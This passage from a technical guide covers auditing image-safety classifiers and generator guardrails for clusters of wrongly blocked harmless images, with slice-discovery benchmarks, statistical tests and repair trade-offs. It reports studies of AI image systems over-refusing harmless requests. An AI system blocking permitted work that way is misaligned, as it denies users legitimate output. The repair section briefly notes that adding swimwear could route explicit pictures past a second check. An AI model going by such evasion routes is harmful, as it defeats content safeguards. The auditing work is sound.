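Planted errors can also make a method look worse than it is, because a trained model has other weaknesses and the method gets no credit for finding them. Domino therefore also simulated models whose errors outside the planted group were random, and scores on these were often higher. For photographs, the simulated models were wrong 60% of the time inside the group and 25% outside it. The swimwear classifier's error rates are 20% and 0.3%, so its cluster stands out much more clearly, but a developer would need far more images to collect enough errors.

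Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, compared four methods on models with planted errors. Some models were trained on artificial pictures of simple shapes, in which the team controlled every feature. The team mislabelled certain combinations of features during training, so they knew exactly where each model would fail. They planted similar errors in models trained on MSCOCO photographs, for example on zebras or on elephants with people.

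| Method | Groups found in artificial pictures | Groups found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

PlaneSpot, the team's own method, clusters images on a two-dimensional map of the model's internal representation. For artificial pictures, the team counted a group as found if a method's slices together covered at least 80% of it. Only slices in which at least 80% of the images belonged to that group counted. For photographs, the team lowered both thresholds to 50%, but every method still did worse.

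In artificial pictures, where the team knew all the weak groups, 2% to 9% of the slices matched none of them. The team could not calculate this share for photographs, because the models used there might have had weaknesses the team did not know about.

When a model had more groups, the methods found a smaller share of them, often because they merged several groups into one slice. If a nudity classifier wrongly blocks swimwear, breastfeeding and classical paintings, a method could therefore return a single slice that looks like "bare skin". A developer should check whether a broad slice contains several narrower groups with different causes.

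It remains unclear whether errors planted through wrong labels resemble natural ones. Zhang and colleagues at Apple provide some evidence in their tests of GH-ESD, which also covered a clustering method called FACTS. FACTS scored 100% on Precision@10 for Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, but only 28% on real errors made by object detectors. The team had to adapt FACTS to object detection, which may explain part of the drop. Testing on real errors also takes a lot of labor, since annotators spent 1,500 hours matching the errors to groups.

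### Scores from different papers

Chen and colleagues, who developed HiBug2, found no standard way to evaluate slice discovery methods. Rankings of these methods vary considerably between papers. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* compares four methods on 886 public settings from the Domino team's benchmark. The table gives each method's Precision@10.

| Method | Misleading correlations | Rare groups | Wrong labels |
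|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |

PlaneSpot did best in Plumb and colleagues' tests and worst in this one. The datasets and measures differ, so neither result shows that PlaneSpot is good or bad in general. In each comparison, the best method overall was the one that the team running it had just introduced. The results may still be right, but a developer should try more than one method on their own classifier.

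Even results on the same dataset can differ widely. On Waterbirds, Domino's Precision@10 was 100% in Zhang and colleagues' tests but 53% when Konforti and colleagues tested it on an ordinary neural network. They took their validation images from the training set, where the misleading backgrounds are common and the groups with errors are therefore rare. This probably made the test harder.

Konforti and colleagues also looked beyond the top ten images. On average, only 5% of all the images in Domino's best-matching Waterbirds slices belonged to the known groups, the same share as for plain k-means. The highest-ranked images were therefore useful clues, but the error rate of the whole slice would have been weak evidence about the group.

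A method's high score on one standard test also does not reliably predict its score on another. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Domino scored 90% on a set of celebrity faces but only 24% to 27% on NICO++, whose misleading contexts are more complicated. GH-ESD scored 100% on the celebrity faces and 64% to 69% on NICO++.

These scores depend on existing labels, so a method gets no credit for finding a group that nobody has labelled. MCSD's measure of coherence, the number of links between neighbouring images inside a slice, does not need labels. It ranks the four methods in almost the same order as Precision@10. However, MCSD was designed to maximise this measure, so its high score is not independent evidence that it works.

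### Groups found in hospital data

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) looked for naturally occurring errors in a model that detects enlarged hearts. It clustered 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 groups and compared these with 17 groups based on labels such as sex, age and type of image. Accuracy varied more across the discovered groups (61% to 92%) than across the labelled ones (80% to 94%).

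The study also reports specificity, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate (FPR). The FPR was about 6% overall, 11% for Black patients, and 17%, 24% and 98% for three discovered groups.

The 98% figure is less informative than it looks because the clustering algorithm used the model's predictions, and this group was distinguished mainly by its high scores. A group of images that a model tends to call positive will have many false positives. The group with an FPR of 24% also had high scores, but it was associated with pacemakers too, so a developer can test the finding by measuring the FPR on a new set of X-rays that show pacemakers.

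Many of the 15 groups had no clear explanation, and the team used the word "unknown" in its descriptions of seven of them. Two other groups had similar descriptions but differed by 6 points in accuracy, which suggests that the available labels leave out something important.

### Do the groups help people?

The controlled study by Johnson and colleagues tested whether slices help people form correct hypotheses about a model. Each of the 15 students saw 12 groups of 20 photographs in which an object detector had made natural errors. Four groups came from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four from a naive baseline that picked errors at random. The students did not know which method had produced each group.

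The team then tested the descriptions on other photographs. They used CLIP to rank photographs by similarity to each description and labelled up to 40 that matched. For 136 of the 180 descriptions, they found at least 15 matching photographs, which they considered enough for a test.

Of the descriptions of Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 35% for the random errors, a benefit of 38 points. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 57 points, but the true uncertainty is probably greater because the same students and groups appear several times.

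The study challenged several common assumptions:

- **A coherent group is a real weakness.** The number of photographs that fitted a description had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether the description was correct.
- **People will see the same pattern.** For 30% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three students gave different descriptions.
- **A group that is easy to describe is more useful.** Students found PlaneSpot's groups significantly easier to describe than random errors, but their descriptions were not significantly more likely to be correct.

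This is good evidence that Domino can help, but the study was small, used everyday objects, and tested errors where the detector had missed an object rather than raised a false alarm. Experienced moderators looking at images blocked under a familiar policy might do better or worse than these students.

### Testing a finding on new images

As the earlier example of dogs on beaches showed, the measured error rate in a discovered slice can be much too high, because the algorithm chose those images partly for their errors. Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer examines 200 groups, each with 300 harmless images and a true FPR of 0.5%. Each group will contain 1.5 false positives on average, but the worst will usually contain five or six, giving it a measured FPR of about 2%, four times the true rate. On new images, its rate would most likely fall back towards 0.5%.

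A developer can avoid both problems with a four-step test:

1. **Discover on one half of the data.** Split the harmless images at random and search for groups in only one half. Keep near-identical images, and images from the same user, in the same half.
2. **Fix the description in words.** Write it clearly enough for someone else to apply, for example "one or more adults in swimwear, in any setting". Decide in advance how large a difference in FPR would matter.
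3. **Gather new images that match.** Start with the unused half and add images from another source if there are too few. The people who select and review the images should not know the classifier's decisions.
4. **Re-measure the FPR.** Confirm that the images are harmless under the policy, run the classifier with the same settings, and compare the result with the FPR on other harmless images.

In step 3, the developer needs images that represent the whole described group. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) introduces SemSlicer, a tool that aims to find every example matching a written description. The paper recommends using automatic discovery to suggest hypotheses, then testing them on complete groups like these. If there are too many matches to review, a random sample is better than the closest matches, which may be unusually clear examples.

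A second source of images is useful even when the unused half of the collection contains enough images for a test. If most of the swimwear pictures come from one shop, both halves may share its lighting or watermark. A high FPR in both halves could then be due to those features rather than the swimwear.

If the test fails, the developer can revise the description but needs fresh images to test the new version, because rewording it until the same images give a high FPR would be another search for errors. If the test succeeds, the described group has a high FPR, and paired edits can help show which feature is responsible.

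### Testing 200 candidates

Slice discovery can produce hundreds of candidates, and some will pass a statistical test by chance. At the 5% level, a test wrongly flags a group with no real problem 5% of the time. If a developer tests 200 worthless candidates, the expected number of false findings is

200 × 0.05 = 10

The simplest way to correct for testing many clusters is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 tests and a significance level of 0.05, a candidate cluster would need a p-value below 0.00025. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it can also reject many real clusters.

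The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes it as a widely adopted way to limit the expected share of flagged groups that are false. The developer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

pₖ ≤ (k / m) × q

and flags the first k groups. Here q is the highest acceptable share of false findings. With 200 candidates and q = 10%, the limits are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020, 0.0025 and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.0019 and 0.0060, and all the others are above their limits. The procedure flags the first four groups, while the Bonferroni correction flags only one.

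If none of the groups has a real problem, every flag is false, so in that case the procedure limits the chance of flagging any group at all. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) explains this in its account of simulated audits.

With enough data, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, therefore test whether a group's FPR exceeds the average by more than a chosen margin. They used data on 6,781 people to test COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and examined 58 groups defined by combinations of race, gender and age. Their method flagged groups whose FPR was more than 5 points above average, while limiting the expected share of false flags to 10%. It requires only data not used for training, with the model's predictions, true outcomes and group labels.

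Splitting the data also reduces the number of tests that need correction. If ten of the 200 worthless candidates pass by chance on the first half, only those ten need testing on new images. At the 5% level, an average of 0.5 of them would still pass by chance, and correcting for ten tests would reduce this further.

The number of significant results can be higher than the number of separate problems. When Chen and colleagues fixed one slice, the model also improved on slices that shared some of its tags. "Swimwear", "swimwear at a beach" and "women in swimwear" could all pass the test because of the same fault.

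### How precise is the new rate?

Suppose the developer gathers 300 new harmless images that match a description, and the classifier flags 12 of them. The measured FPR is

12 / 300 = 4%

A different 300 images would give a slightly different result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[p + z² / (2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / (4n²))] / (1 + z² / n)

With p = 0.04, n = 300 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is about 2.3% to 6.9%. The lower end is more than four times the swimwear classifier's overall FPR of 0.5%, so the result would be strong evidence of a cluster. It would not show that the FPR is 5 points above average, the margin that Cherian and Candès used.

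Four times as many images make the interval about half as wide. If the classifier flagged 48 of 1,200 images, the FPR would still be 4% and the interval would be 3.0% to 5.3%.

A small test can also miss a real cluster. If the true FPR is 4%, a sample of 40 images has about a one-in-five chance of containing no false positives. Johnson and colleagues could use samples of this size because they were looking for differences of at least 20 points.

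These intervals assume that the developer chose the group before measuring its FPR on the new images. If 12 flags in 300 were the worst result from a search through many groups, the interval would not account for that selection. The interval also does not account for mistakes about which images are harmless, or for a sample that differs from real traffic.

### Choosing a method

The four approaches are most useful together. Labelled-group audits are a sensible start where labels exist, and clustering and named hypotheses can find further candidates. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which searches for failures of image generators, notes that embedding clusters often lack coherence and that tag-based methods can find only problems present in the test images. Counterfactual edits can partly fill gaps in the test images by creating new ones, and they provide the best evidence about causes.

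All four approaches need a reliable judgment of which images are harmless. The table lists their other requirements.

| Approach | What it can discover | Does it support a causal claim? | Labels and model access | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled-group audit | Differences between groups that someone has already labelled | No, because the groups may differ in other ways | Group labels and the classifier's decisions | Misses unlabelled groups and has too few images for many combinations |
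| Embedding clustering | Unlabelled groups that the embedding separates | No, because the images may share several features | No group labels; usually only decisions or scores, but some methods need the classifier's internals | Returns mixed groups or exaggerates their error rates |
| Named hypotheses | Groups with a feature that a person or model proposes and a tagger can recognise | No, but it suggests which feature to edit | No existing group labels; a tagger and the classifier's decisions, or a special classifier with concept labels for CB-SLICE | Never proposes the right feature, tags images wrongly or produces many chance findings |
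| Counterfactual edits | The effect of a chosen feature, or of features found by an automated search | Yes, if the edit changes only that feature | No group labels; the ability to run the classifier on edited images | Changes other features, leaves editing traces or loses pairs when the editor refuses |

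## Can the audits scale to frontier multimodal models?

Most of these methods assume a single classifier whose decisions the auditor can read. A service such as ChatGPT's image generator is harder to audit because it runs several checks in a row, draws a different picture each time and can change without notice. A well-designed search over thousands of groups can cost only a few hundred dollars in image fees, so access is a larger obstacle than price. Usually only the company can see which check blocked a request and what the blocked picture looked like.

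### The layers around ChatGPT Images

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, describes three checks:

1. A language model compares the request with the content policy and refuses it if it breaks the policy.
2. A "safety reasoning model" examines all the text and images that go into the generator. OpenAI trained it to consider the intent of a prompt as well as the policy. If it finds a violation, generation stops.
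3. The same reasoning model examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

The generator can also be too cautious without refusing anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained that version's "thinking" mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. If a generator did this to a harmless request, someone who asked for a swimmer in a bikini might get one in a wetsuit. Counting refusals would miss this, so an auditor should also check whether each picture matches its prompt.

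Small false-positive rates (FPRs) add up across layers. If three checks make mistakes independently, with rates f₁, f₂ and f₃, then

FPR of the guardrail = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × (1 − f₃)

If each of the guardrail's three checks blocks 1% of harmless requests, and the checks err independently, the guardrail blocks 3.0% of harmless requests. If each check blocks 10% of swimwear requests, the guardrail blocks 27% of them. Without independence, the swimwear figure could be anywhere from 10%, if all three checks block the same requests, to 30%, if no two checks block the same one.

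### Which layer refused?

An outsider who sees only a refusal cannot tell which of the three checks caused it. For example, a request for a picture of a woman breastfeeding in a park might fail because the first check reacts to the word "breastfeeding", or because the generator drew far more nudity than the user wanted and the last check correctly blocked the picture. The user experiences an over-refusal either way, but only the first case is a classifier's false positive.

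Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface (API) sometimes learn more about a block. The error message in the forum complaint mentioned earlier, *API Issue*, gives its stage and category. But when a developer asks for several pictures in one request, the service may return fewer without explaining what happened to the rest. The complaint also describes requests that the API refused but ChatGPT accepted, so an audit of one may not apply to the other.

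Outsiders can look for indirect clues about which check refused a request. OpenAI says the fastest version of Images 2.6 takes about six seconds to draw a picture, so a refusal after one second probably came before the picture was finished. If a prompt fails every time it is repeated, a check on the prompt probably stopped it, but if it fails only occasionally, the refusals may depend on the picture. These clues aren't conclusive, because a language model's decision about the same prompt can also vary, and every picture from a prompt may share the feature that triggers the check on the picture.

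The company can settle the question with its logs. For each request, a useful log records every check's version, decision, score and policy category, along with any generated picture. It should also record what the later checks would have decided if an earlier one had not stopped the request.

Suppose users make 1,000 harmless requests for swimwear pictures. The prompt check blocks 200 of them. The output check would block 150, including 100 that the prompt check already blocks. An ordinary log records only the first block, so it shows 200 blocks by the prompt check and 50 by the output check. Repairing the prompt check would leave 150 requests wrongly blocked, though a developer reading the log might expect 50. To find this out before the repair, the developer has to generate the 200 missing pictures internally and run the output check on them.

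OpenAI made a similar comparison for harmful pictures when it tested Images 2.0. Its automated grader labeled 685 pictures from the standard mode as policy violations. The image check caught 598 of these, the prompt check caught 529, and the two together caught 658. The two checks had 469 catches in common, close to the 462 we would expect if they worked independently. The same test on harmless requests would give each check's FPR and show how often both wrongly block the same request.

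### What OpenAI discloses

The results in OpenAI's 2.5 card come from prompts that the company designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the main model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the guardrail blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. The card gives no false positive rate for harmless requests. A guardrail that refused every request would let no unsafe pictures through, so these results cannot show whether the guardrail over-refuses.

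The results by category suggest where to look for excessive caution. For sexual content, the guardrail blocked 89.1% of the adversarial prompts, and 10.4% led to a safe picture. For political content, it blocked 9.2%, and 90.4% led to a safe picture. Because protection against sexual content depends much more on blocking, harmless requests near that subject may be more likely to be refused. With harmless requests near political subjects, excessive caution might more often change the picture instead.

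OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, so the 2.5 results may not apply to the current service. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for the new version, covering its safety evaluations and safeguards. It also lists a card for OpenAI's classifier of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and that card has more information about differences between groups.

### Error rates for child-safety classifiers

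François, Mitchell and colleagues called on developers to publish how well their classifiers work, and suggested reporting detection and error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region (*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, April 2026). At the time, a company choosing between CSAM classifiers usually could not even find out how they worked.

Knowing how a classifier works would help predict which groups of harmless images it wrongly flags. Some classifiers learn directly from confirmed abuse images, and others combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age. A combined system seems especially likely to flag a baby in a bath, because it could correctly detect both nudity and a young child and still wrongly classify the image as abuse.

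OpenAI's November model card (2026) has a section on demographic performance. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed.

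These figures measure recall, so they do not show whose harmless photographs the classifier flags. Low recall could accompany a low FPR if the classifier gives lower scores to all pictures of darker-skinned people. That would fit Leu and colleagues' audit, in which three nudity classifiers flagged fewer harmless pictures of darker-skinned people. But a classifier that is worse at judging pictures of one group could have both low recall and a high FPR for that group. A card needs to give both rates for each group to distinguish these cases.

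Some early users' results concern false alarms more directly. According to Newsroom America, reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Some of the other 28% could have been known abuse material rather than harmless images. To find groups among the harmless images, fal would need to record what each one showed.

### OVERT and harmless prompts

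Outsiders can still measure how often a whole guardrail refuses harmless requests. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for four image generators, including DALL-E 3, which they tested through both its API and a ChatGPT page. They counted a refusal whenever a system returned no picture or a completely masked one. One of their prompts was for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the game Minecraft.

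The main test has 1,800 harmless prompts, divided equally among nine subjects. A second set has 1,785 harmful prompts, which the team made by rewriting the harmless ones. The table gives the share of prompts each system refused.

| System | All harmless prompts | Harmless, about sex | Harmless, about a person's privacy | All harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
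| DALL-E 3, API | 18.5% | 34.0% | 7.5% | 57.2% |
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% | 36.5% | 88.0% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.0% | 14.5% | 54.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3 refused 88% of the harmless prompts about a person's privacy, while the API version refused 7.5%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that both use the same filters and that ChatGPT applies a stricter policy, but they could not check this from outside.

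Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This trade-off does not explain every mistake, since FLUX refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts about illegal activities but only 58.4% of their harmful counterparts. ChatGPT also refused more of the harmless prompts, 74% against 67%, but Cheng and colleagues tested only about 100 prompts of each type in this comparison, so the difference could be due to chance.

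These rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience, because the team used another model, Chameleon-7B, to select harmless prompts that were likely to cause a refusal. The team also used a language model to decide which prompts were harmless. People who checked samples agreed with its labels for more than 92% of the prompts in every category, but a small share of the refusals may be correct.

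Even a harmless prompt can produce a harmful picture. By majority vote, three vision-language models classified 10.8% of the pictures Stable Diffusion generated from harmless prompts as harmful. An output check that blocked those pictures would be working as intended. An auditor therefore needs separate labels for the prompt and the picture to measure the FPR of each layer.

All these generators are now old, and newer ones may refuse much less. In the stereotype test described earlier, GPT Image 2 failed to return a picture for only 0.3% of prompts, although those prompts were very different from OVERT's. OVERT's subjects are also broad. A developer who knows that a system refuses 34% of harmless prompts about sex still doesn't know whether the problem is breastfeeding, sculpture or sex education. A language model could propose narrower groups by reading the refused and accepted prompts,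 which are already text and so don't need captions.

### Refusals to edit a photograph

Image editing adds an uploaded picture to the request. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested editing systems including OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image. They used 330 safe and 330 unsafe images from UnsafeBench, divided equally among 11 risk categories, and sent each image with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three reduced risk, for example by blurring sensitive details, and three asked the system to make the image harmful.

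For safe images in the sexual category, GPT allowed 60.4% of the requests and Gemini 65.2%. A perfect system would allow 66.7%, because it would refuse the three harmful instructions out of nine.

The category's 30 safe images give 270 requests, 180 of them harmless. GPT allowed about 163 requests in total and Gemini about 176, so GPT must have refused at least 17 of the harmless requests (9%) and Gemini at least 4 (2%). The actual numbers are probably higher, because both systems also allowed some harmful edits. If they allowed harmful edits of these images at the same rate as for safe images in general, the FPRs would be about 19% for GPT and 9% for Gemini. These estimates are rough because the category has only 30 images.

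The results for all 11 categories are more reliable. On safe images, GPT refused 7.0% of harmless edits and Gemini refused 10.9%. Yang and colleagues report higher over-refusal scores, 11.5% for GPT and 14.0% for Gemini, because they also count refusals to blur or soften unsafe images.

The team then sent the same instructions with 200 everyday photographs. GPT refused 0.7% of the harmless edits and Gemini refused 3.6%. The FPR on harmless images from the risk categories was therefore about ten times as high for GPT and three times as high for Gemini. The instructions were identical, so the difference must come from the images. This is good evidence that harmless pictures on sensitive subjects form a slice with a high FPR, but the slice is too broad for a developer to know what to fix.

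The true gap may be larger. To avoid doubtful labels, Yang and colleagues chose the safe images that OpenAI's public moderation model scored lowest. That probably excluded many harmless images that a guardrail would block, such as breast examinations and realistic nudes.

The study also includes an unusually clear case of tracing blocks to their source. The team ran Alibaba's open Qwen editor on its own computers and compared it with the version that Alibaba hosts. The local version refused nothing, while the hosted version blocked 1.5% of harmless edits of safe images, so the software around the model was probably responsible. These blocks all appeared as technical errors, so an auditor who discarded failed requests would have concluded that the hosted version refused nothing.

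### The cost of searching many groups

Suppose an auditor describes images with 20 attributes, such as clothing, setting and art style, and gives each attribute five possible values. The number of ways to combine two values from different attributes is

(20 × 19 / 2) × 5 × 5 = 4,750

At 300 images per combination, the auditor needs 1,425,000 images. At the prices Yang and colleagues paid, generating them would cost about $16,000 with GPT ($0.011 each) or $56,000 with Gemini ($0.039 each). Checking that the images are harmless would take a person almost 4,000 hours at ten seconds per image.

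An adaptive search spends most of its images on the groups that look worst. Assume that the ordinary FPR is 0.5% and that the auditor wants to find clusters with an FPR of 20%:

1. Test 20 images from each combination and keep those with at least one block. This takes 95,000 images, and about 453 ordinary combinations survive by chance.
2. Test 40 new images from each survivor and keep those with at least two blocks. This takes about 18,000 images and leaves about eight ordinary combinations.
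3. Test 300 new images from each remaining combination, which takes about 2,400 images.

The total is about 115,000 images, or 8% of the original number, plus a few hundred for each real cluster. A cluster with an FPR of 20% has about a 99% chance of reaching the third stage, but one with an FPR of 4% has only a 27% chance, so an auditor who wants to find clusters with low FPRs needs more images in the first two stages.

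Sharing images between groups saves even more. Every image has a value for all 20 attributes, so it belongs to 190 of the 4,750 combinations. If the auditor mixes the values evenly, each combination appears in one image out of 25, so 300 × 25 = 7,500 images are enough to give each combination 300. Retesting the 20 worst combinations on 300 new images each adds 6,000. The 13,500 images would cost about $150 with GPT or $530 with Gemini, and checking them would take about 38 hours.

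This works best when the auditor can generate images or write prompts as needed, because an ordinary collection rarely contains every combination. The auditor has to leave out combinations that make no sense, such as swimwear in an operating theatre. One cause can raise the rate of wrongful blocking in several overlapping groups, so the auditor should compare a combination such as "swimwear and oil painting" with other swimwear images before treating it as a separate problem.

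This search is a cheaper way to test named hypotheses, so it shares the limits listed in the previous section's method table.

### Random outputs

A generator draws a different picture each time, so the same harmless prompt may pass once and fail the next time. This makes paired tests harder to interpret. Suppose a prompt has a 10% chance of being blocked on each attempt. If an auditor runs it twice, the two decisions will differ with probability

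2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

An auditor who changed "man" to "woman" in such prompts would see 18% of decisions flip even if the change had no effect. To measure this baseline, the auditor can run the unchanged prompt twice and count how often the decision flips, which is the equivalent of a sham edit. The net change in the FPR is still useful.

For a group's FPR, new prompts are more informative than repeated ones. If n prompts each run m times, and the results for the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is roughly

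n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If you run 300 prompts five times each and runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,500 results give about as much precision as 500 independent ones. Running 1,500 different prompts once each would give a much more precise estimate for the same price. Repeated runs are better reserved for finding out which layer is responsible.

### Silent updates

Companies can change a filter without renaming the product. OpenAI's guide to its public moderation models says the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, so developers who rely on its scores may need to adjust their thresholds. If an auditor tests pictures of women on Monday and pictures of men on Friday, the effect of an update on Wednesday could look like a gender gap.

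Testing the groups in random order prevents this mistake. The auditor can also rerun a fixed set of prompts or images every day. If the block rate for that set jumps from 2% to 5%, the guardrail has probably changed, and the auditor should analyse results from before and after the jump separately.

For the moderation model, outsiders can often avoid the problem. OpenAI's *omni moderation latest* page lists dated versions that developers can select to keep the model's behaviour consistent. The model is also free and returns a score for each category, including sexual content, violence and self-harm in images. An outsider could run Domino or a full set of paired edits on it. But the image generator uses a separate reasoning model, so any cluster found this way is only a candidate to test on the generator.

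### Video

Video multiplies the chances of a false alarm. If a service checked every frame and each had an independent FPR of 0.1%, a ten-second clip with 240 frames would have an FPR of

1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ = 21%

Neighbouring frames in a real video look almost the same, so they are not independent. If all 240 frames always got the same decision, the clip's FPR would be 0.1%. The true FPR lies between that and the figure for independent frames, so an auditor has to measure it on whole clips and cannot calculate it from a test on still images.

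Checks on single frames can also miss context. In *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026), the video company Runway describes a system that checks frames while the user watches and stops the stream if it finds a problem. It checks the whole video again before the user can download it, because a frame that seems fine alone may be harmful in context. Missing context could also cause false positives, since a single frame of a wrestling match or a birth scene might look like assault when the full clip makes the situation clear.

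An auditor of such a system should record whether and when each stream stopped. The frames just before each stop are the natural ones to caption or cluster. Comparisons between clips should also account for early stops, because the frames after a stop were never tested.

### Images that nobody may keep

Images that a guardrail has blocked are the best material for a search, but a company may not be able to keep them. CSAM is illegal to possess in most places, as Rodriguez and colleagues note. A developer cannot assume that a flagged image is a harmless family photograph until someone has reviewed it. Other blocked uploads may show medical conditions or naked adults, and users may not have agreed to let researchers see them.

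A developer could compute an embedding and a few tags when the guardrail blocks an image, then delete the image. The developer could still cluster the images and compare FPRs, provided that reviewers had already judged which images were harmless. But nobody could later look at the images in a cluster to see what they shared, or add a tag that nobody had thought of before the images were deleted. Embeddings can also contain personal information, as the X-ray study mentioned earlier found, so deleting the image does not remove every privacy concern.

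François and colleagues propose closed evaluation servers for CSAM classifiers. A trusted organisation, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, would keep a verified test set. Developers would submit their models and receive results broken down by type of content and demographic group, without seeing the images.

The same arrangement would also work for measuring false positives, and the test set would be easier to assemble because it would need only harmless images, not the illegal ones required to measure recall. Families could volunteer beach and bath photographs, and hospitals could supply medical pictures with patients' consent. The server would protect the families' and patients' privacy while still giving an FPR for each group. This test would not find the unexpected groups that appear only in real traffic.

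### Developers and outsiders

Developers can find rare groups much more easily than outsiders can. OpenAI reports 4 billion images a week, so a group that makes up one image in a million would still provide 4,000 a week. An outsider would have to guess that the group exists before testing it. Anthropic has searched its own text traffic in this way, using Clio to cluster flagged conversations.

| Task | Developer with full logs | Outsider |
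|---|---|---|
| Measure over-refusal in a chosen group | Yes, on real or test requests | Yes, on test requests |
| Find groups nobody has named | Yes, by searching blocked and accepted traffic | Only within the images or prompts they collect |
| Identify the layer responsible | Yes, by running every check on the same request | Sometimes, from error messages or indirect clues |
| See a generated picture that was blocked | Yes, if the company may keep it | No |
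| Test one fixed version | Yes | Only if the service offers dated versions of every layer |
| Publish an unfavourable result | Only if the company agrees | Usually |

Outsiders are still valuable because a company may have little reason to look for these errors or publish them. If a service gave approved auditors the stage, category and version behind each refusal, they could do most of the attribution themselves without full access. An outsider who finds a group with a high FPR can also publish the prompts or images, so the developer can rerun them with full logs and find the check that wrongly blocked them.

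## What does correcting a false-positive cluster cost?

A developer who has confirmed a false-positive cluster and found the check responsible has four main options: raise the classifier's threshold, retrain the classifier with more harmless examples from the cluster, send blocked images from the cluster to a second check, or narrow the policy. Each can let through harmful images that share the cluster's feature, so the developer has to measure recall inside the slice as well as the false-positive rate (FPR). For a swimwear cluster, that means collecting harmful images that show swimwear and counting how many the classifier still catches.

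### How each repair can fail

Raising the threshold takes one line of code, but the new threshold applies to every image, so the classifier will also miss more harmful images that have nothing to do with swimwear.

Retraining on harmless swimwear pictures changes how the classifier handles the kind of image it wrongly blocks. But if the developer doesn't also add harmful swimwear pictures, the classifier may learn to treat swimwear as a sign that an image is safe.

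A second check is a slower, more accurate model that runs only on blocked images matching the cluster's description and releases those it classifies as harmless. It doesn't run on the harmful images that the classifier let through, so it cannot raise recall, and it will probably lower recall by releasing some harmful images by mistake. People trying to get explicit pictures past the filter could also add swimwear so that their pictures are sent to the second check.

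A narrower policy might ban sexual acts instead of "sexual content". It would permit some images that the old policy banned, and the classifier may apply the new policy badly.

The swimwear example from earlier illustrates these risks with numbers. The classifier blocks 2,000 of 10,000 harmless swimwear pictures and catches 9,500 of 10,000 harmful images. Suppose that 500 of the harmful images show swimwear and the classifier catches 480 of those. The results after each repair are invented but plausible.

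| | FPR, swimwear | FPR, other images | Recall, swimwear | Recall, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 20% | 0.3% | 96% | 95.0% |
| Higher threshold for everyone | 8% | 0.12% | 84% | 87.8% |
| Retraining with harmless swimwear only | 2% | 0.3% | 60% | 93.2% |
| Second check on blocked swimwear | 2% | 0.3% | 91% | 94.8% |

After retraining, the number of harmful images in the slice that get through rises from 20 to 200, but overall recall falls by less than two points because the slice contains only a small share of all harmful images. A developer who checks only overall recall could therefore miss the increase, just as one who checked only the overall FPR could have missed the original cluster.

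The developer can also compare the repairs by how many harmless images each one releases for every extra harmful image it lets through. The ratio is about 4 to 1 for the higher threshold, 10 to 1 for retraining and 72 to 1 for the second check. The second check would examine only 2,480 images, so even a slow model would be practical.

Narrowing the policy changes which images count as harmful, so the developer should report recall under both the old and the new policy. Suppose the new rule permits 100 of the 500 harmful swimwear images, and the classifier catches 384 of the other 400. Recall under the new policy is still 96%, but 116 of the original 500 images now get through instead of 20.

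Measuring recall inside a slice takes more harmful images than most test sets contain. A random sample of 1,000 harmful images would include about 50 with swimwear. If the classifier caught 48 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 99%, which is too wide to rule out a substantial loss of recall.

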